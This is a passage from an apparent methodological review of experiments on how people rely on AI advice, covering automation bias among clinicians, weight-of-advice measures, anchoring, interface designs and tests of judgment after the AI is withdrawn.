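- Accuracy with wrong advice is 41%.

People in a no-AI arm also change some answers when they get a second look. If 57 of the 60 who were right keep their answer and five of the others correct themselves, the arm finishes with 62% accuracy, so the loss from wrong advice is 21 percentage points. Without the AI, 95% of the people who were right keep their answer, compared with 65% in the AI arm. The AI therefore accounts for 30 of the 35 points by which the AI arm falls short of 100%.

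Many studies report only how often people's final answers match the wrong advice. In this example, at least 33 people match it because they switched, but any of the ten who already had that answer and kept it would match it too. The loss from wrong advice avoids this problem because it compares whole arms. It also doesn't require people to write down an answer first, which may change how they respond to advice.

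For each case, researchers should randomly assign some people to receive right advice and others to receive wrong advice. Real systems tend to make mistakes on cases that people also find hard, so comparing the cases an AI gets right with those it gets wrong would exaggerate the damage done by its errors.

Some jobs consist entirely of checking an AI's work. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people judged whether an AI had extracted the right values from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. A person who rejects every value will catch every error, so researchers need to count the correct values people reject as well as the wrong values they accept. People in a no-AI arm could extract values from the same tables by hand, which would show whether checking an AI leaves more errors in the data than doing the work unaided.

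### Clinicians with faulty AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Experience seems to help, but nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the study can't show how much the right suggestions helped and how much the wrong ones hurt. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 80% alone, wrong suggestions account for nearly all of their 36-point gap. If they would have scored 60%, right suggestions account for more than half of it.

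*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a trial with a no-AI baseline, found a smaller loss. Sarah Jabbour's team gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly without AI. A standard AI model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and deliberately biased models lowered it by about 11. One biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, which might have exposed the bias, but the images did not significantly reduce the harm.

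Similar errors occur with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to see ChatGPT's advice on six cases, either without errors or with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The group with error-free advice averaged 85% and the other group averaged 73%, even though all of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the loss on those cases was about twice the difference between the averages. The comparison group had correct AI advice instead of no AI, so this trial also measures the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice together.

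One proposed solution, called selective prediction, is for the AI to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. Developers usually evaluate this by simulation, assuming that doctors who get no prediction will decide just as they would without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease separately, because a patient can have any combination of them. One randomly assigned group saw all of its predictions. For the other group, the system replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

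| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its usual level. But clinicians still left more conditions untreated than they did without AI, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it wasn't one. The increase in untreated conditions was 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether that difference was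 statistically significant.

The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could explain part of any difference from the baseline. The system for withholding predictions was unrealistically good because it used the patients' known diagnoses to find every wrong prediction. It also hid a few correct ones to mimic an imperfect system, but a real system would let some wrong predictions through too.

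Given this result, the cases on which an AI declines to advise may not be a valid no-AI baseline for a trial, although they are convenient because every deployed system with selective prediction produces them. Clinicians in those cases know that an AI has looked at the patient, and they appear to treat patients differently as a result.

### A hiring experiment

Advice can also be wrong in a way that shows only across many cases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen job applicants for 16 occupations, using CVs of similar quality on which names and affiliations indicated each applicant's race. Either of two equally qualified applicants is an acceptable choice, so the mistake lies in consistently choosing people of one race.

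People who worked without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, on average chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases, so the AI is the likely source of the bias.

Auditing only the AI would show an employer its bias, but not how much of that bias reached the final decisions. Counting only how often managers overrode the AI could falsely reassure the employer, because a few overrides might do nothing to correct the racial imbalance. A study should therefore compare the share of each racial group that people select in each arm.

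### Relying too much or choosing the wrong moments

Following wrong advice can be reasonable. If an AI is right 90% of the time, and a less accurate person can't tell which cases it gets wrong, that person should follow its advice every time, even though some of it will be wrong.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It defines reliance as the probability of following the AI when its advice differs from the person's own judgment. People can lose accuracy by following the AI too often, too rarely or in the wrong cases.

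Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 scans. Each scan either shows a disease or doesn't, so either the doctor or the AI is right, but not both. The AI is right on 80% of the 50 clear scans and 30% of the 50 blurred ones. The doctor can see which scans are blurred.

| Decision-maker | Follows the AI on | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | None | 45 |
| Actual doctor with AI | 42 clear scans, 28 blurred | 59 |
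| Ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI 70 times | 50 clear scans, 20 blurred | 67 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 50 clear scans | 75 |

The doctor makes 16 fewer correct decisions than the ideal. Eight of the 16 are due to following the AI 70 times instead of 50, because even an ideal decision-maker who followed it 70 times would get only 67 right. The other eight are due to following it on the wrong scans.

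The two problems need different remedies. Suppose a warning makes the doctor follow the AI on only 50 scans, the ideal number, but with the same mix of clear and blurred scans as before. The doctor now follows it on 30 clear scans and 20 blurred ones and gets 55 right, fewer than before the warning. Teaching the doctor that the AI struggles with blurred scans would help much more.

This benchmark measures how well people use an AI, not whether the AI has weakened their judgment. The doctor in the example falls well short of the ideal but still makes 14 more correct decisions than without the AI. A trial needs the no-AI arm to measure that improvement and the ideal benchmark to measure the remaining shortfall.

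The benchmark also assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows how often the AI is right in each kind of case. An experimenter can estimate this from the data, but participants may have had no chance to learn it. They would then fall short of the benchmark even if they reasoned perfectly from what they knew.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. The questions came from versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

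Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. In Study 1, people answered 45.8% of questions correctly without AI. Those with access to the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right, about 25 points higher than without AI, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points lower.

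Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

People accepted the chatbot's wrong answers about 80% of the time in Study 1 and about 73% of the time across all three experiments, and both figures are cited. In one of the experiments, some people received money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they were right. That group followed wrong answers only about 58% of the time, which lowers the pooled figure.

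Both figures cover only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. In Study 1, they consulted it on about 53% of the questions where it was set to give a wrong answer, so they followed its wrong answer on roughly 0.53 × 0.80 = 42% of them. Many would have given the tempting answer anyway. Participants didn't record an answer before consulting the chatbot, so nobody can tell directly how many switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

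If having the chatbot available affects only the questions on which people consult it, the randomised comparison implies a loss of 14.3 ÷ 0.53, or about 27 percentage points, on those questions. This assumption is plausible because people in Study 2 who rarely or never used the chatbot did about as well as people without it. The loss is large, but much smaller than a reader might infer from the 80% figure.

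In Study 3, Shaw and Nave found that people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers more often when they were paid for correct answers and given feedback. Rejections rose from 20% to 42% of the questions on which people consulted it. Everyone also answered one question without the chatbot, and those answers improved too, so the rise in rejections alone may overstate how much more closely people scrutinized the chatbot's advice.

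| Condition | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

The difference between the two losses could easily be due to chance, but there's no sign that payment and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice relative to what people could do alone. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles both with and without the AI.

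### How a higher average can hide lost scrutiny

In Study 1, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people who had access to it still did better overall. Averaging 71.0% and 31.5% gives about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people without AI. Let p be the share of questions on which the AI is right. Using the rounded effects:

change in average accuracy = 25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

The result is positive whenever p is above 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5% (about 36% with the unrounded effects). An AI that was wrong on six questions out of ten would therefore still raise the average score.

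This calculation assumes that the gain and loss stay the same however accurate the AI is. They probably don't, because people may check a system less if it has nearly always been right. But such a change would barely affect the average. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the formula predicts an improvement of 23 points. If complacency doubled the loss from wrong advice to 30 points, the improvement would still be about 22 points.

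Studies need to report scores on right and wrong advice separately. Many real systems make too few errors for a trial of ordinary size to measure how people handle wrong advice, so experimenters often add some. Adding many can make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. It is safer to plant a few errors in long runs of good advice, as Skitka did, and to recruit enough participants to make up for how few errors each one sees.

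### Giving up "I don't know"

Independent judgment includes recognising when you don't know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose ones that the model used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer, and the researchers counted blank answers and random typing as declining.

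In the first four experiments, people with AI access chose whether to ask for its answer. In the last one, Study 4, the answer appeared automatically. Some groups in Studies 2 to 4 earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI available |
|---|---|---|---|
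| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The effect is large in every comparison. Without payment, accuracy also fell, from 27.5% of questions to 9.2% across Studies 2 to 4, so some people must have given the AI's answer when they would have been right without it. Someone who copied every AI answer would have had a similar score, of at least 6%, because one of the 18 AI answers recorded in the later experiments, that the turtle in *Momo* is green, is on the paper's list of acceptable answers. A few others would count as right if shortened.

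In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With payment, it was 37.7 and 73.5. People without AI also declined less often in this study than in the others. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that asking about confidence may have encouraged them to guess. Experimenters can check for this by asking only a random half of each arm to rate their confidence.

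Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that having AI available would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies that tested it. In Study 3, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI (from 32% to 41%) and by 6 with it (from 2% to 8%), and the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. The relative increase was much larger with AI. People with AI therefore still responded to the cost of being wrong, but they declined far less often than people without it.

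The averages in Study 3 imply that, under the payment rule, not declining cost people with AI about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

### Was it sensible to trust the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. The tool was unreliable, but whether it was sensible to trust it depends on what participants could know, and they didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions it would get wrong.

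Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%:

0.10q − 0.10(1 − q) > 0, so q > 0.5

Here q is the chance that the answer is right. People with AI and payment reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100. If that figure reflects how likely they thought they were to be correct, answering was the right decision given that belief. Without payment, a wrong answer cost nothing, so people had no financial reason to decline.

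Someone used to ordinary chatbots could reasonably have held this belief. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three leading models, and ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right by the paper's list of acceptable answers. A participant who assumed that the survey's unnamed AI was about as accurate had good reason to follow its advice.

Other results suggest that people could have delegated more carefully. In Study 3, payment reduced how often people asked for the AI's answer, from 5.3 questions out of six to 4.5. It also raised their accuracy from about 11% to 16%, although the advice was no better. Evidently they had knowledge or doubts they hadn't been using, or they looked the answers up elsewhere, which the experiment didn't record. But saving effort can be sensible in a survey that pays 30 pence.

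The experiments on puzzles and simulated flights are stronger evidence of poor judgment. Shaw and Nave's participants could check the chatbot's answers with simple arithmetic. Some learned after every question whether they had been right, yet still followed most of the wrong answers. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always accurate and could see them on the same screen as the faulty instructions.

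A follow-up to the film experiments could settle the question by telling participants how often the AI is right and randomly varying that rate. With the same payments, people who have no idea of the answer should usually say "I don't know" if the AI is right only 20% of the time and follow it if it is right 80% of the time. If "I don't know" almost disappeared in both groups, sensible delegation couldn't explain the change. If it disappeared only in the 80% group, the original participants had probably made a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar AI and been unlucky.

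## Measuring how far advice moves a judgment

People can follow advice part of the way. A pathologist who thinks 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous might see an AI's estimate of 60% and settle on 50%. Counting accepted and rejected answers would miss this change, so researchers who study numerical judgments measure how far people move towards the advice.

### The judge-adviser experiment

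Most of them use a design they call the judge-adviser system. The judge is the person making the decision, and the adviser can be another person or a machine. The judge records a pre-advice answer, sees the adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers summarise the movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − pre-advice answer) ÷ (advice − pre-advice answer)

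Suppose a homeowner expects a repair to cost £100, an AI suggests £160, and the homeowner settles on £130. The weight of advice is 30 ÷ 60 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the homeowner had stayed at £100, and 1 if they had adopted the AI's figure.

Some people would have changed their estimate without any advice. Suppose homeowners in a second-look arm also start at £100 on average, think again without the AI and finish at £106. They have moved a tenth of the way towards a figure they never saw. The share of the distance that is due to the advice is therefore:

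(130 − 106) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.4

In a real experiment, the advice will be above some people's first answers and below others', so upward and downward drift could cancel out in a simple average. Experimenters can avoid this by working out what advice each person in the second-look arm would have received and measuring how far they moved towards it.

An extra arm that answers twice without advice matters most when first answers are imprecise and the advice is accurate. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates in front of them. In a statistical model of the final answers, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own earlier one, and its influence was greater under time pressure. But an accurate AI's estimates would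 partly predict the second answers even if the experts ignored them, because both depend on how many tumour cells are in the image. A group that estimated twice without the AI would show how well its estimates predict answers they couldn't have affected.

### Problems with the weight of advice

The ratio becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the homeowner starts at £100 and the AI suggests £102, a final answer of £103 gives a weight of 1.5, and £99 gives −0.5. If the AI also suggests £100, the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually drop such cases. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, left out the 2.33% of first answers that matched the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, excluded forecasting-game rounds in which the advice was less than five units from the first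 answer.

Many researchers also change weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. As Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, point out, someone who moved away from the advice then looks like someone who ignored it, which makes people seem more receptive to advice than they are. Rosbach and colleagues describe an alternative that always falls between 0 and 1:

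|final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

This removes the out-of-range values but gives some very different responses the same score. With a first answer of £100 and advice of £160, final answers of £145 and £190 both score 0.75.

An average weight can also hide how individuals used the advice. If half of a group ignores the advice and half copies it, the mean weight is 0.5, although nobody combined the advice with their own estimate. Soll and Larrick plotted the weights from their experiments and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024). Himmelstein (2022) found three peaks in each of three other studies of advice-taking.

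Love and colleagues got a different result in their own experiment, where a simple averaging model best fitted the behaviour of the 89 participants. In each of many rounds, participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's recommendation, answered again and then received feedback.

For research on deliberation, the share of people who copy the advice is more informative than the mean, because someone who copies a figure may not have used their own estimate. But averaging the advice with one's own estimate doesn't prove deliberation either, because people can do it without asking why the two figures differ.

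Finally, advice can affect people who don't change their answer. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments in which people often kept their first estimate when the advice was close to it, which gives a weight of 0. Yet close advice made them more confident that they were right. An AI that agrees with someone could therefore discourage further thought without changing the answer. To detect this, experimenters should ask for confidence ratings with both answers, in the second-look arm as well as the AI arm.

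### Choices and rankings

A doctor can't move halfway from one diagnosis to another, so researchers need other measures for choices. The share of final answers that match the AI's is a poor measure because it includes answers from people who agreed with the AI from the start.

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, define influence as an AI's capacity to change a person's mind through its output, including how confident they are. They applied a set of measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. One measure divides the number of changed decisions by the number of recommendations. Another, self-anchoring, concerns people who were wrong at first and got correct advice:

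self-anchoring = odds of keeping the wrong answer ÷ odds of switching to the right one

Suppose that, in 100 decisions, clinicians keep a wrong answer despite correct advice 20 times and correct themselves five times. The odds ratio is (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) = 4.75. Campagner and colleagues report a ratio of 6.94 for clinicians reading MRI scans, so these clinicians were much more likely to keep a wrong answer than to correct it after the AI's advice, which agreement rates alone would not have shown. But the measures compare answers before and after advice, so their estimates of the AI's influence include any change that a second look alone would have produced.

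Experimenters can also reveal advice in stages to find out which part matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people answer visual puzzles alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
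| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy, while the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. When the AI's answer conflicted with a person's own, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer.

Researchers can measure how far a person's ranking is from the AI's by counting the pairs of options the two put in a different order. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three comparable stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking set in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's values and background, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. People who started farther from the AI's ranking moved more towards it, but this is partly because someone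 who already agrees with the AI can't move any closer.

### How much weight people usually give advice

Bailey and colleagues combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 39% of the way towards the advice on average (95% confidence interval 37% to 42%). The true figure may be lower, because their analysis suggested that some studies that found smaller movements were missing from the literature.

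People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. With a neutral description, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones. Many of the decisions people bring to chatbots are subjective or uncertain. However, people in most of these experiments got a number from an anonymous adviser, so the averages may not apply to a conversation in which an AI gives reasons.

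Egocentric discounting is the tendency to favour one's own estimate over an adviser's. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two common explanations: people know their own reasons but not the adviser's, and they stay too close to their first answer.

Bailey and colleagues use 50% as the benchmark for a rational weight, since averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. That is the best weight only if the two are equally accurate. In the model that Liu and Sinchaisri use, the best weight is:

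r ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the variance of the judge's own error divided by the variance of the adviser's error. If the two are equally accurate, r is 1 and the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's typical error is half as large as the judge's, r is 4 and the best weight is 0.8. It can therefore be good judgment to give an AI's advice a high weight and stubborn to give it a low one. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people overweighted their own judgments with every type of adviser, even in an experiment where they were told how well both they and the adviser had performed. They missed out on 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

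### Do people prefer advice from algorithms?

Studies disagree about whether people give more weight to algorithms or to other people. Love and colleagues describe an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) in which people lost more trust in an algorithm than in a human after seeing each make the same mistake, an effect called algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, when people considered an algorithm suitable for the task. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, cite evidence that aversion is stronger on subjective tasks.

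Whether people prefer AI advice to human advice can also depend on who the human adviser is. Fu and Hanaki asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then showed them an estimate from GPT-4, another student or a linguist. The students relied more on GPT-4 than on other students. They also relied more on GPT-4 than on linguists in the main experiment, but a later experiment found more reliance on linguists.

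The result can depend on how researchers average the data. In Liu and Sinchaisri's game, 69 people forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications for a grant. The experimenters presented advice as coming from an organisation's AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but had set all the numbers in advance.

| Supposed adviser | Average of each person's weights | Weight fitted to all rounds together |
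|---|---|---|
| Organisation's AI | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Personal AI | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Human expert | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The organisation's AI comes last by one method and first by the other. The fitted weight gives more influence to rounds in which the advice was far from the first answer:

fitted weight = Σ(gap × movement) ÷ Σ(gap²)

Suppose someone ignores advice that is 10 units away and moves 80 units towards advice that is 100 units away. Their average weight is (0 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.4, but their fitted weight is 8,000 ÷ 10,100 = 0.79. Neither method is wrong, so researchers should choose one before seeing the data. The experiment isn't good evidence for any ranking of advisers, because the confidence intervals for the fitted weights overlap widely and each adviser appeared with different tasks.

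Language models have also made these comparisons harder, because people may now suspect that a human adviser is an AI. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues asked people whether they had been chatting with a human or an AI. Everyone in the chatbot arm answered correctly, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed they had talked to a human. Comparing the arms as assigned still measures the effect of the actual adviser, but it is a weaker test of how people respond to an adviser they believe is human. Excluding people who thought their human adviser was an AI can introduce bias, because it removes people from only one arm.

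### Anchoring

A number can affect people's judgments even when it isn't advice. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. This pull towards a number they have already seen is called anchoring.

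Simmons et al. (2010) describe one explanation for anchoring, in which people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a value that seems good enough. The essay *Anchoring and Adjustment* reports Tversky and Kahneman's finding that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In another experiment, people estimated when Einstein first visited the United States, and the absurd anchors 1215 and 1992 had as much effect as plausible ones.

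Researchers measure the pull with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median with high anchor − median with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

If anchors of 50 and 150 produce median answers of 80 and 120, the index is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means answers moved as far as the anchors did. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel experiment, the index is 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

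The index compares two anchors with each other, so measuring the effect of each one requires a third group that sees no anchor. If the median answer in that group is 90, the low anchor lowered answers by 10 out of a possible 40, and the high anchor raised them by 30 out of a possible 60. The low anchor's pull was therefore 0.25 and the high anchor's was 0.5, but the index combines them into a single figure of 0.4.

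Northcraft and Neale (1987) had estate agents and students value a house after seeing different asking prices. Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) gives an anchoring index of 41% for the agents and 48% for the students. An asking price carries some information about a house, so part of this effect may be reasonable. Requarth's *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026) recounts that German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence and let the result affect it, which is harder to defend.

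An AI's estimate usually gives people information as well as an anchor. To measure the effect of anchoring alone, experimenters can show another group the same number and tell them it is random. If the index is 0.5 for the AI's estimate and 0.3 for the random number, only about 0.2 is due to people treating the number as advice.

### Who should answer first?

If people anchor on whatever they see first, it should matter whether they or the AI answer first. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others had to record a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first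 seems to have made them more attached to their own answers without making them better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Other studies have found clearer benefits. Fu and Hanaki cite research by Yin and colleagues (2025) in which physicians did best when they got AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, and worst when they got none.

*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) found in five studies that people who saw advice before forming an opinion gave fewer estimates close to it than people who answered first. Those who saw the advice first seem to have used it as a starting point and adjusted away from it. However, the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice* reports that people who answered first were less influenced by bad advice and more accurate overall, and that both groups did better than people who got no advice.

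This may differ from the X-ray result because someone estimating a quantity can move slightly away from the advice, while a radiologist has to mark an abnormality as present or absent.

### When measuring influence reduces it

Experimenters need a pre-advice answer to measure how far advice moves each person, but recording one may make people harder to move. Few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot, so a trial that requires everyone to do so may underestimate the AI's influence on ordinary users. A developer could then pass a test of influence partly because the test reduced the influence it was meant to measure.

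The solution is to randomise whether people have to give a pre-advice answer, in both the AI arm and the no-AI arm. Here are possible average final answers for the repair estimate:

| Pre-advice answer | Without AI | With AI suggesting £160 | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | £106 | £130 | +£24 |
| Not required | £104 | £140 | +£36 |

In this example, requiring a first answer cuts the AI's effect by a third. Calculating a person's weight of advice requires their first answer, but experimenters can measure the AI's average effect without one. They can also randomly vary the AI's suggestion and divide the gap in final answers by the gap in suggestions, as in the anchoring index. The groups that gave a first answer still help show who ignored the advice and who copied it.

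People may form a view without writing it down. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) asked students to estimate the calories in various foods. Some knew what the food was and gave their own estimate before seeing five other people's. Others saw six estimates without knowing what the food was. The second group did better, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76 for the first.

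In a second study, students did not have to give a first estimate, and the errors were again 66 and 76. Students seem to have formed an opinion just from knowing the food, and then discounted estimates that differed from it. If so, requiring an answer before advice may affect the results less than experimenters fear, at least on questions where people form an opinion quickly.

A further group could separate the effect of thinking from the effect of committing to an answer. Its members would see the question for a minute before the AI's advice appeared, but wouldn't record anything. If they resist the advice as much as people who first write down an answer, the time to think protects them. If they follow it as readily as people who see it immediately, writing the answer down matters more.

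Experimenters should also control whether the AI is told the person's first answer. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, argue that people who think independently before seeking advice are more likely to reveal their view to the adviser, which can make the advice less independent. A chatbot that is told the person's answer may agree with it, and the weight of advice would then be low or impossible to calculate because the advice had moved towards that answer.

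### Interfaces that require effort first

If answering first does protect people's judgment, designers could make it part of the product. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their 199 participants chose which ingredients to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but didn't eliminate it, compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this reliance, so a company that relies on user ratings might remove the most effective designs.

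In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested written justification. University students drafted a proposal for a data analysis, then each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions contained deliberate flaws, such as a misapplied theory with invented references or a recommendation to use irrelevant data. The main comparison involved 129 students, some of whom had to explain in writing why they accepted or rejected each suggestion.

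| Suggestions | Accepted without justification | Accepted with justification |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 65% | 41% |
| Sound | 81% | 86% |

The students who had to justify their decisions became more selective, whereas the radiologists who answered first became less likely to agree with the AI in general. This may be partly because Tao and colleagues made students justify rejecting a suggestion as well as accepting it, so students couldn't save effort by rejecting everything. Even so, many of the justifications were superficial, and students accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. All the students got AI suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether their final proposals were better or worse reasoned than if they had revised them alone.

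Making advice harder to get can reduce its influence without making people more selective. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, people had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal AI's forecast. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds when the code had four characters and 24.6% when it had ten. Of the 69 participants, 20 never obtained it, including some who tried but ran out of time. Experimenters who test such an interface need to report both how often people get the advice and how much weight they then give it. If half the participants get the advice and move 40% of the way towards it, the average answer moves only about 20% of the way.

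## Testing people's judgment after the AI is taken away

People who have worked with an AI may do better or worse without it than if they had never used it. In a withdrawal test, experimenters randomly assign people to practise a task with the AI or alone, then take the AI away and give everyone the same new problems. This measures the carry-over from using the AI, which would bias the estimate of the AI's effect in a crossover trial.

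Let Y(practice, test) be a person's score, with the first word giving how they practised and the second how they took the test. The lasting effect of the AI is:

E[Y(AI, alone)] − E[Y(alone, alone)]

It is tempting to compare people's scores with the AI to the same people's scores without it:

E[Y(AI, AI)] − E[Y(AI, alone)]

The drop in people's scores when the AI is taken away mostly reflects how good the AI is. Suppose people score 90% with an AI and 70% once they lose it. Practising with the AI may have harmed their judgment, improved it or had no effect, depending on whether people who practised alone score above, below or at 70% on the same test.

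| Unaided score after practising with AI | Unaided score after practising alone | Lasting effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| 70% | 60% | +10 points |

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI fact-checking tools in which researchers measure both quantities and report them together. The protocol also includes a group that does an unrelated activity instead of practising. Without this group, a trial might show that AI users and people who practised alone do equally well later, but not whether either group learned anything.

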